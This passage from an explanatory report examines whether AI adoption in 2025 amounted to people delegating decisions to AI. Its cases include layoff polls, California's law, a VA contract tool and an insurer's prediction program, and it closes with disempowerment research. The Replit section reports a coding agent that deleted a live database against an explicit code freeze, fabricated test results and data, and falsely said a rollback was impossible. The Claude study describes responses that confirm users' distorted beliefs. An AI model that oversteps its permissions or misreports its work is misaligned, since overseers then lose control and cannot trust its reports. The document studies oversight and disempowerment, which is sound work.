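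A later poll, ResumeTemplates.com's *3 in 5 Managers Use AI to Decide Who Gets Laid Off* (2026), reports that 43% of respondents had let AI make a layoff decision without human review at least occasionally. The poll, which also used Pollfish, included only managers at companies with more than 500 employees who already used AI for decisions about their staff, so it can't show growth since 2025. Among managers who were very confident in AI's layoff decisions, 80% let it decide unsupervised at least occasionally, compared with 3% of those with no confidence. That may mean managers delegate more as they trust AI more, but respondents who click the strongest answer to every question would produce the same pattern.

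Together, these polls make it likely that managers consulted AI on many personnel decisions in 2025 and that some followed its advice without much thought. They don't give a usable estimate of how many dismissals AI decided.

### California's ban on AI-only firing

On September 30, 2026, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed SB 947, known as the No Robo Bosses Act, which takes effect on July 1, 2027. According to National Law Review's *California’s ‘No Robo Bosses Act’*, an employer may not rely "solely" on an automated decision system to discipline or dismiss someone. If the employer "primarily relies" on such a system, a person must corroborate the output using the data behind it or other evidence, such as personnel files, the employee's work or witness interviews. If the reviewer can't corroborate the output, or finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer can't use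 it for the decision.

The first rule covers decisions that the employer has handed over, and the second is aimed at rubber-stamping. The second is more ambitious because it specifies what the reviewer has to examine, so a manager who only clicks "approve" on a list of names would not satisfy it. But the act doesn't define "primarily relies", and an employer could avoid the duty by arguing that a score was only one of several factors. The courts will probably decide whether that argument works.

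Newsom had vetoed a broader bill in October 2025. Elletson (2025) reports in *Calif. Gov. Vetoes Regulation Of AI In Employment Decisions* that Newsom agreed unregulated use of AI could harm workers, but objected to "unfocused notification requirements" for businesses using even "the most innocuous tools". The vetoed bill would have applied to nearly all employment decisions, including hiring and promotion, according to National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace*. The new act covers only discipline and termination, and leaves out raises and promotions, which more managers in the Resume Builder poll said they used AI to determine.

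The act's sponsor, Senator Jerry McNerney, pointed to workplace-management software that had led to people being fired by mistake, according to ITPro's *California bans firing by ‘robo boss’*. The law is evidence that legislators took such cases seriously, but not that they were common. It may eventually produce better evidence. An employer that primarily relies on a system to dismiss someone will have to tell that person so in writing and confirm that a human corroborated the output. Nobody had records like that for 2025. (The notices go to individual employees, so researchers would still have to collect them.)

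### The Veterans Affairs contract tool

In February 2025 an executive order gave US federal agencies 30 days to review their contracts and grants. The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs hospitals and clinics for military veterans, had tens of thousands of contracts. Sahil Lavingia, a software engineer from the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the cost-cutting body that Elon Musk then led, joined the effort on March 17. He had no experience in health care or government. By his second day he had finished the first version of an AI tool to find contracts that the VA could cancel.

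ProPublica, an investigative news organization, obtained the code and in June 2025 described how it worked. The program gave a language model roughly the first 2,500 words of each contract, with instructions to spare work that involved direct patient care. Contracts that the model classified as inessential got the label "MUNCHABLE". The tool flagged more than 2,000 contracts.

The output had serious errors. The model valued more than a thousand contracts at $34 million each, though some were worth as little as $35,000. It flagged a core part of the VA's purchasing system because Lavingia's instructions didn't explain how the department operates or which contracts the law requires. It also flagged internet service, which ProPublica attributes to unclear and conflicting instructions. Lavingia used older models available through the VA, and experts told ProPublica that those models weren't capable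 of such a complex task.

The tool could not cancel contracts. Lavingia said he gave VA employees the list, with the flagged contracts at the top, and that no contract ended "without human review". He told ProPublica, "I would never recommend someone run my code and do what it says." He acknowledged the errors in contract values but said VA staff later corrected them. A VA spokesman said agency contracting experts and senior staff reviewed each contract several times before a decision.

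Critics doubted that these reviews were adequate. Scott Amey of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, told ProPublica that the VA's stonewalling gave people no reason to be confident that anyone had done the necessary work. VA employees said the process was so opaque that they couldn't see who made the final decisions. ProPublica found that the VA had canceled at least two dozen contracts on the list, including one to maintain a gene-sequencing device used in cancer research. This overlap doesn't show that the tool caused any of the cancellations.

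The VA's inspector general published a review of the cancellations in September 2026. Military Times' *VA terminated $1.1 billion in contracts after DOGE requests, watchdog finds* (2026) reports that it covered 2,210 contract actions. The VA had terminated 435 of them, terminated and later reinstated 100, and never terminated the other 1,675. (The 2,210 actions are not the same set as the tool's list, despite the similar size.)

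These totals suggest that officials didn't simply cancel everything the tool flagged. If the inspector general's review captured nearly all of the cancellations, the VA terminated about 535 contract actions, including some before Lavingia had written any code. Even if every one of them had been on his list, that would be only about a quarter of the 2,000 or more that the tool flagged. The totals don't show whether officials rejected most of the flags after careful review or never got around to many of them. They also don't show how closely anyone read the contracts that the VA did cancel.

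Some of the weakest review happened before the tool existed. On February 21, 2025, officials were told to review 1,049 contract actions in under 11 hours, which would have given one person working alone about 38 seconds for each. Several offices shared the work, so the real time was longer, but some didn't finish. Four days later, VA advisers and DOGE representatives directed officials to terminate the contracts anyway. The number of proposed terminations fell as the reviews continued, which suggests that more time changed the result.

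The inspector general found that contracting officials generally complied with federal rules. The VA said its "methodical and careful review process" had prevented any harm to care. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who had requested the investigation with Senator Angus King, said the report confirmed that the VA had "recklessly cancelled hundreds of contracts". ProPublica reported that the senators had also asked about the use of AI, but the findings Military Times describes include no assessment of the tool.

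The VA reinstated nearly one in five of the contracts it had terminated, though not always quickly. One of these, for auditing the invoices of companies that perform disability examinations, was not in effect for about six months.

This case is best described as people acting on a tool's recommendation after a review of uncertain quality. People chose the goal of cutting contracts and signed the terminations. The tool probably had the most influence over which contracts they looked at. A reviewer can keep a useful contract that the tool flagged by mistake, but is unlikely to look for a wasteful one that it placed near the bottom of the list.

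### Predicted nursing-home stays

Insurers had used software to review care for years before coding agents appeared. One of the best-documented disputes concerns nH Predict, a program from naviHealth, a subsidiary of the US health insurer UnitedHealth. The patients belonged to Medicare Advantage plans, privately run alternatives to the government's insurance for older people. The program predicted how long a patient leaving the hospital would need care in a nursing home or rehabilitation center by comparing the patient with records of earlier patients.

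UnitedHealth has said that the program doesn't make coverage decisions. It says the prediction helps staff tell families and caregivers what care a patient may need, and that decisions follow Medicare's criteria and the terms of the plan. STAT, a health news outlet, reported in 2023 that managers had told staff to keep stays within 1% of the length the program predicted. If that is accurate, employees formally made the decisions but had little freedom to depart from the prediction.

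Patients' families sued in November 2023. They alleged that UnitedHealth used the program to override doctors, that more than 90% of appealed refusals were reversed, and that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. The 90% is a poor estimate of how often the program was wrong, because people with strong cases are more likely to appeal. But at the alleged appeal rate, about 998 of every 1,000 refusals would stand without being challenged. In February 2025 a federal judge dismissed most of the claims and let two proceed, including one for breach of contract. The plan's documents had told members that clinical staff and physicians would make these decisions. The ruling did not determine whether the allegations were true.

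A Senate subcommittee reported in October 2024 that UnitedHealthcare, the group's insurance arm, refused 10.9% of requests for this kind of care in 2020 and 22.7% in 2022. The company said the report mischaracterized its practices. Stricter instructions to human reviewers could also have raised the rate, so the increase doesn't show how much of it the software caused.

If the families are right, staff were approving the program's recommendations with little real review, whereas UnitedHealth's position is that the software was only assisting staff. The share of cases in which staff departed from the prediction would help decide between the two accounts, and tests for rubber-stamping need this kind of figure. A successful appeal can restore payment but not the care a patient missed by going home three weeks early.

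Most of the disputed conduct happened before 2025, and nH Predict is a statistical prediction program rather than an agent, so the case is not evidence that delegation rose in 2025. It does show that an organization could come close to delegating consequential decisions without using any of the products counted in the 2025 adoption figures.

### Replit's agent and the deleted database

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was building an application with an agent from the coding platform Replit. He had declared a code freeze, a period in which nothing should change. According to the AI Incident Database, which collects reports of harm from AI, the agent reportedly deleted the live database during the freeze, despite repeated instructions not to make changes. It also reportedly fabricated test results and data.

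The agent then wrongly told Lemkin that he couldn't restore the database with a rollback, which returns a project to an earlier saved state. LatestLY's *Replit AI Goes Rogue* reproduces a post in which Lemkin wrote that the rollback did work. Fortune (2025) reports that he recovered the data manually.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable" and said it should never have been possible. In posts that The Stack quotes, Lemkin accepted that every tool has flaws but asked how anyone could use this one in production if it ignored orders and deleted the database.

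Many accounts repeated the agent's explanation that it had "panicked instead of thinking". Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze* adds that the agent rated the catastrophe 95 out of 100. Both statements are text the model generated when Lemkin questioned it, so they are poor evidence of what caused the deletion. The agent had also just given him false information about the rollback.

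Lemkin had explicitly told the agent to change nothing, so he did not delegate the decision to delete his database, and no one approved a recommendation to delete it. The incident is like the breakdowns Tang and colleagues found in session logs, where violating an explicit instruction was a common problem. It is evidence about how reliably agents follow instructions, and counting it as delegation would make people seem more willing to give up decisions than they were.

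The agent did, however, have access to the live data. The freeze was an instruction that the software didn't enforce. If the agent had been free to change live data before the freeze, someone had already delegated ordinary changes to that database, even though nobody had delegated this one. Replit's main remedy was to restrict access. Masad said the company had begun to separate development databases from production ones automatically, so that an agent working on new code couldn't reach customers' data. Replit also improved its rollback system and developed a mode in which users could plan with the agent without risking live code.

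Anthropic's study rated 0.8% of agent actions as irreversible, and a classifier given the log would probably have put the deletion among them. Lemkin did recover the data, by trying the rollback after the agent had told him it was impossible. If he had believed the agent, he might never have recovered the database.

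## Whether more delegation means less human control

The warning about gradual disempowerment concerns people's influence over society, which neither a deleted database nor a count of AI-written lines measures. Getting from figures on AI use to a conclusion about influence takes an argument with several steps:

1. People are using AI for more and more of their work.
2. When they do, decisions pass from them to the AI.
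3. Decisions that have passed to AI are hard to take back.
4. So people's influence over what happens is falling.

The 2025 figures mostly address the first premise, and they support it well. They apply to the second mainly for small choices, since Claude made about 80% of the execution decisions in Claude Code sessions but only 30% of the planning decisions. They provide little evidence on the third, because an adoption figure doesn't show how easily a company could stop. A handful of cases do provide some, but it is mixed. Klarna recruited people again after cutting back, whereas some programmers turned down METR's paid trial because they didn't want to do half of their work without AI.

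Some writers have used part of this argument. In September 2025, Anthropic got as far as the second premise when it said the jump in directive use suggested that AI's responsibility was growing. It later said those figures had overstated the trend. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) cites ChatGPT's more than 800 million weekly users, but as a reason to study whether AI use disempowers people, a question it notes had received little empirical work.

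Benjamin Boudreaux, a policy researcher at the research organization RAND, comes closer to making the whole inference. In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), he says that each choice to delegate may make sense, but that "thousands or millions of these very reasonable decisions add up" until no human is really deciding anything. He describes a path society might take, and cites no adoption figures to show that society has taken it.

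### The objection to adoption metrics

*A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment*, a short forum post, argues that many proposals for tracking disempowerment don't separate uses of AI that empower people from those that disempower them. If everyone used AI to write all of their code, "that doesn't necessarily mean they are disempowered", and many people would just see AI doing a lot of valuable work for them.

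Some programmers describe their own experience this way. Obie Fernandez, whom Willison (2025) quotes, wrote that agents take over the mechanical part of programming and leave him with "judgment, tradeoffs, and intent", which he considers the core of what he offers. Boudreaux says AI has in many ways increased his agency, because he can now build apps and simulations he never expected to be able to make.

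Suppose a bakery owner who used to rent a standard booking system, with no say in how it worked, now has an agent build one for her. If she makes seven of the ten planning decisions and the agent makes nearly all of the execution decisions, AI has made most of the choices in the new system, but she has more influence over it than she had over the old one. Her case would add to any adoption figure and satisfies the first two premises, but the conclusion is false for her.

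Kulveit and colleagues recognized this problem in the original paper. Their first listed research priority was to distinguish AI that augments human capabilities from AI that displaces human influence, according to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026). The disagreement is therefore mostly about what would count as evidence.

The forum post suggests combining adoption metrics with other sources, such as interviews with people who use AI in a particular job. It also mentions formal measures of power, which roughly capture how well someone could achieve a range of goals, but says they are probably not enough on their own. It gives the example of a person with a remote control for the universe, who isn't particularly empowered if nobody has explained the buttons.

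The post therefore suggests that people may be losing control of a system if they become less able to predict the important things it will do. A team could test this by asking a developer, before she runs her program, what will happen when a customer leaves the address blank or pays twice. If her answers are much less accurate for code that an agent wrote than for code she wrote herself, she has lost some control of the agent's code, even if she approved every line.

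The post also proposes asking people whether they feel disempowered, and testing whether they are rubber-stamping AI decisions.

### Seeding errors to test reviewers

An organization can test for rubber-stamping by sending human overseers examples they ought to flag and seeing whether they do. A software team might mix changes with known flaws into the agent's ordinary pull requests and count how many the reviewers stop. Someone outside the review has to keep a list of the flawed changes and block any that get approved before they reach customers.

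Suppose a team's reviewers see 3,000 real changes in a quarter and flag 90 of them as flawed, which means they approve 97%. The same approval rate can go with very different reviewing, depending on how many of 50 seeded flaws the reviewers catch:

| Seeded flaws caught | Estimated real flaws | Real flaws flagged | Real flaws missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 of 50 (60%) | 150 | 90 | 60 |
| 5 of 50 (10%) | 900 | 90 | 810 |

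The estimate divides the 90 flagged flaws by the catch rate. It assumes that the seeded flaws are about as hard to spot as the real ones. If the seeded flaws are easier to spot, reviewers have missed more real flaws than the table shows. The estimate is also rough, because with only 50 seeded flaws, a catch rate of 60% has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points.

Claude Code users approve nearly all permission prompts, and seeded errors could also show how carefully they read them. The software team would need to run the same test on human-written code. If reviewers caught 60% of the flaws in both kinds of code, AI wouldn't be the reason they missed the rest.

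A commenter on the post agreed that the test was a good idea and thought it would catch many failures of oversight, but mainly those that testers expect and can easily build an example of. The test also ignores the incentives of the reviewer's institution. An organization worried about liability may be unwilling to act, or it may respond slowly to a failure that someone correctly identified. A related problem arose in the Department of Veterans Affairs contract reviews, when advisers directed officials to terminate contracts that some offices hadn't finished reviewing. Perfect scores on a seeded-error test wouldn't have helped, because the advisers didn't wait for the reviewers.

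### How authority can move before anyone decides to move it

People who worry about gradual disempowerment can accept that AI-written code is often harmless and still reply that authority may shift without anyone deciding that it should. Competition is one reason. The Decoder's *Study warns*, a summary of the paper by Kulveit and colleagues, lists market pressure, AI's advantages in scaling and gaps in regulation as incentives to adopt AI. It also describes what the paper calls relative disempowerment, in which people lose influence over the economy even though society as a whole is prosperous. The bakery owner's experience therefore doesn't settle the matter, because the owner could have a better booking system and more income while people in general had less say over prices, jobs or laws.

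The software company that He and colleagues followed is a small example of authority moving this way. A target for output led to a near tripling in the share of pull requests that no other person reviewed, even though, as far as the study reports, nobody told the engineers to stop reading each other's code.

Habit can have the same effect. Boudreaux says he writes down his own ideas before asking a model anything, because he worries he'll tend to accept whatever it gives him. In Claude Code, more experienced users use auto-approval more, although the logs don't show how closely they watch. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* warns that such small losses of control might go undetected until people have ceded authority.

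For this reason, Boudreaux considers trends more important than levels. He would track how often people override AI recommendations, how much time they have to decide, and whether the AI's authority covers one task or many. These are sensible measures, but trends can be ambiguous too. Suppose an AI system's recommendations are wrong 12% of the time and people override 10% of them, always correctly. They catch about 83% of the errors. A year later, they override only 2%, again always correctly. If the system now errs 2.4% of the time, people still catch about 83% of the errors, and nothing has gone wrong. If it still errs 12% of the time, they catch only about 17%. Planting known errors each year and measuring the share that people catch would help to distinguish these two cases.

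The reply gives a good reason not to be reassured by the low level of decision delegation in 2025. But a steep rise in the number of AI users still isn't evidence of delegation, because it doesn't measure the trends that matter, which are how often people override AI or how much authority it has.

Whether a loss of influence is permanent depends on the third premise. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that dependence on AI doesn't necessarily produce disempowerment. For disempowerment to be permanent, people would have to lose both their influence and every realistic means of restoring it. Boudreaux gives three ways this could happen. AI systems in control might not hand power back, people might no longer have the skills to take over, and removing AI from many institutions at once might be too costly and complex. The first was not an obstacle for Klarna, whose managers could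 recruit more people. The other two are closer to problems that already exist in a mild form, such as the loss of coding skill that some Anthropic engineers feared.

### RAND's model of decisive coalitions

In *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* (2026), Boudreaux and the mathematician Alvin Moon try to define the loss of control precisely enough to measure it. They use social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups make decisions. Their central concept is the decisive coalition. In the standard definition, a coalition is decisive between options x and y if the group chooses x whenever every member of the coalition prefers x, whatever everyone else prefers. A decisive coalition is minimal if it would stop being decisive after losing any member.

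They propose three metrics: the distribution of decisive coalitions, the size of the minimal ones, and their composition. A committee of three that votes by majority shows why composition matters. Any two members are decisive, so there are three minimal coalitions. Now replace the members one at a time with AI systems:

| Committee | Minimal coalitions | Humans only | Mixed | AI only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
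| Three humans | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Two humans, one AI | 3 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| One human, two AIs | 3 | 0 | 2 | 1 |

The number and size of the minimal coalitions never change. After the first replacement, the committee still can't approve anything without a human vote. After the second, the two AI systems can outvote the remaining person on everything, and if they run on the same model, they may agree nearly every time. Moon and Boudreaux want to detect this kind of nonlinear change, which a count of AI systems in use wouldn't show.

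The model has three mechanisms by which AI reduces human agency:

- Human disenfranchisement: Fewer people take part in the decision.
- AI enfranchisement: AI systems gain decision-making power of their own, as on the committee.
- AI agenda control: AI systems affect which options reach the people who decide.

In the formal end state of the process, a single minimal coalition is decisive for all choices. A human dictator would also fit that description, so whether it means humans have lost agency to AI depends on who or what is in the coalition.

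#### The model applied to a code change

If a human must approve each pull request, the agent that fixes the online shop's double payment is not decisive alone. Its code merges only if the reviewer agrees, so every coalition that can merge it includes a person.

If changes merge automatically once they pass the tests, the agent alone decides on any change that passes. This is disenfranchisement, because the reviewer no longer has a say. The tests still limit which changes can go through, but that limit is much weaker if the agent also writes them. By contrast, an example of AI enfranchisement would be a project that requires two approvals and lets an AI reviewer give one of them, which would leave one person in the decision instead of two.

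Agenda control is harder to notice. Suppose the agent works out ten designs for the fix and shows the reviewer two. She picks one, and nothing merges without her approval, so the agent still isn't decisive alone. But it eliminated eight designs before she saw any of them. If she would choose between any two designs according to a fixed ranking of all ten, the agent could get any design except her least favorite chosen by pairing it with one she likes less.

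The reviewer could reject both designs or ask for more, which limits the agent's power over her options. But the agent's selection can matter even if the agent has no goal of its own. If it leaves out a design that would take longer to write but be easier to undo, she never weighs that option. Boudreaux calls agenda control "practically invisible" for this reason. It may also be common, since Claude stopped most often in Anthropic's logs to offer the user a choice between approaches.

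| Arrangement | Is the agent decisive alone? | What the human controls |
|---|---|---|
| A human must approve | No | Whether the change merges |
| Passing tests trigger a merge | Yes, for changes that pass | The tests, if a person wrote them |
| The agent shows two of ten designs | No | The choice between the two, or neither |

Decisiveness applies to a particular choice. In all three arrangements, the developer who assigned the bug still decided that someone should fix it, and the shop's owner can still withdraw the agent's access. An agent that merges its own bug fixes is therefore very far from the model's end state, where one coalition is decisive for everything.

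The model's main weakness for judging delegation is that it counts a person who approves everything without looking as a member of the coalition. If every merge needs her approval, then under the formal rules every decisive coalition includes a human, even if she never reads the code. Moon and Boudreaux recommend minimum levels of human participation in high-stakes areas such as critical infrastructure, but a rubber-stamping reviewer could satisfy that requirement. Any such minimum should probably come with a test of whether reviewers catch errors.

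They also recommend that organizations assess whether they could restore human decision-making, which means keeping the necessary expertise and institutional knowledge. This directly addresses the third premise. A company could test this by having people do some of the work without AI for a week and recording what they could no longer do. In June 2026 RAND was still developing the "agency audits" that would apply the model to real decisions, so the model defines more clearly what to measure but provides no estimate for 2025.

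### Disempowerment patterns in conversations with Claude

In a study published in January 2026, Sharma and colleagues looked for disempowerment in people's real requests to an AI system. Two of the study's four authors worked at Anthropic, and the other two, Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, had co-written the paper on gradual disempowerment. Sharma and colleagues call a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgments are not authentically their own, or their actions don't fit their values.

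This definition excludes much of what adoption figures count. Neither deferring to an AI system nor losing a skill is disempowering in itself. In the researchers' view, someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but has GPS is no worse off. An employer who let Claude choose whom to dismiss would have delegated a consequential decision, but would not be disempowered if the choice fit the employer's values. The definition also concerns individuals in particular situations, and Sharma and colleagues write that gradual disempowerment could happen with or without much situational disempowerment.

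The researchers analyzed 1.5 million consumer conversations on Claude.ai from December 12 to 19, 2025. One Claude model first removed those with little relevance, such as purely technical ones. A stronger model then rated the rest from "none" to "severe" for three kinds of potential disempowerment. The researchers measured potential because a conversation seldom shows what a person truly values or what they did afterwards. Anthropic gives the approximate rates:

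| Potential for | Example | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distorted beliefs | Claude confirms a user's theory that relatives are spying on them | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Distorted value judgments | Claude declares a user's partner "toxic" and the user accepts it | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Distorted actions | Claude writes a breakup message and the user sends it unchanged | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

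(The examples illustrate each kind, not a particular level.)

The last row is closest to decision delegation. It has the lowest rate of severe cases but the highest rate of moderate ones. A case is severe if the user hands over many decisions across different parts of life, and moderate if the decisions are isolated but significant. Someone who lets Claude settle one very important question might therefore count only as moderate, so it is more useful here to combine the two levels, which together cover 13,172 conversations, or about 0.9% of the total.

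People mostly asked for this help, with questions like "what should I do", and usually accepted the answer with little pushback. Anthropic describes this as "people voluntarily ceding" their agency. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, and about 5% of those on health, had moderate or severe potential for disempowerment.

In software development, the rate was below 1%. This is weak evidence that coding agents are harmless, because the study's first step removed purely technical conversations, which were assumed to be irrelevant. Its sample also came from a consumer chat product, while most of the 2025 figures on agents come from coding tools, business traffic and public code. The study and the adoption figures therefore cover largely different activities, so neither can be used to confirm the other's apparent findings.

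Signs that the potential had become real were rarer. About 0.048% of conversations (roughly 720) contained evidence that a user had adopted a distorted belief and acted on it. Another 0.018% (about 270) contained evidence of a distorted action, typically sending a message Claude had drafted, which the user later regretted. These are probably underestimates, since someone who regrets following Claude's advice may never return to say so.

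The ratings are approximate. The classifier came within one level of the human rating in over 95% of test cases, which is a lenient standard on a four-level scale. A classifier that rated everything "mild" would be within one level of every human rating except "severe".

#### Whether the patterns were becoming more common

Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for only a limited time, so the researchers looked for a trend in more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down. Moderate or severe disempowerment potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, with a sharp rise around June. It also became more common within the highest-risk topics, so a shift toward those topics can't explain the whole increase.

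A change in which conversations people chose to rate might explain the rise in the share that were potentially disempowering. Suppose 50 of every 1,000 rated conversations are potentially disempowering, and many of the others are complaints about simple mistakes. If a better model prevents 250 of those complaints, the same 50 conversations make up 6.7% of rated conversations instead of 5%. Sharma and colleagues mention this possibility, along with changes in who uses Claude and how willing they are to discuss personal problems, but they can't separate the causes. The rise is a reason to keep measuring, but not good evidence that people in general were giving up more of their judgment.

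The ratings also cast doubt on self-report as a sign of disempowerment. Users gave potentially disempowering conversations a thumbs up more often than average. Approval fell below average when users had visibly acted on Claude's advice or moral judgment and regretted it, but it stayed high among those who had adopted false beliefs. If asked whether AI had disempowered them, many of the users whose judgment it had affected most would probably say no.
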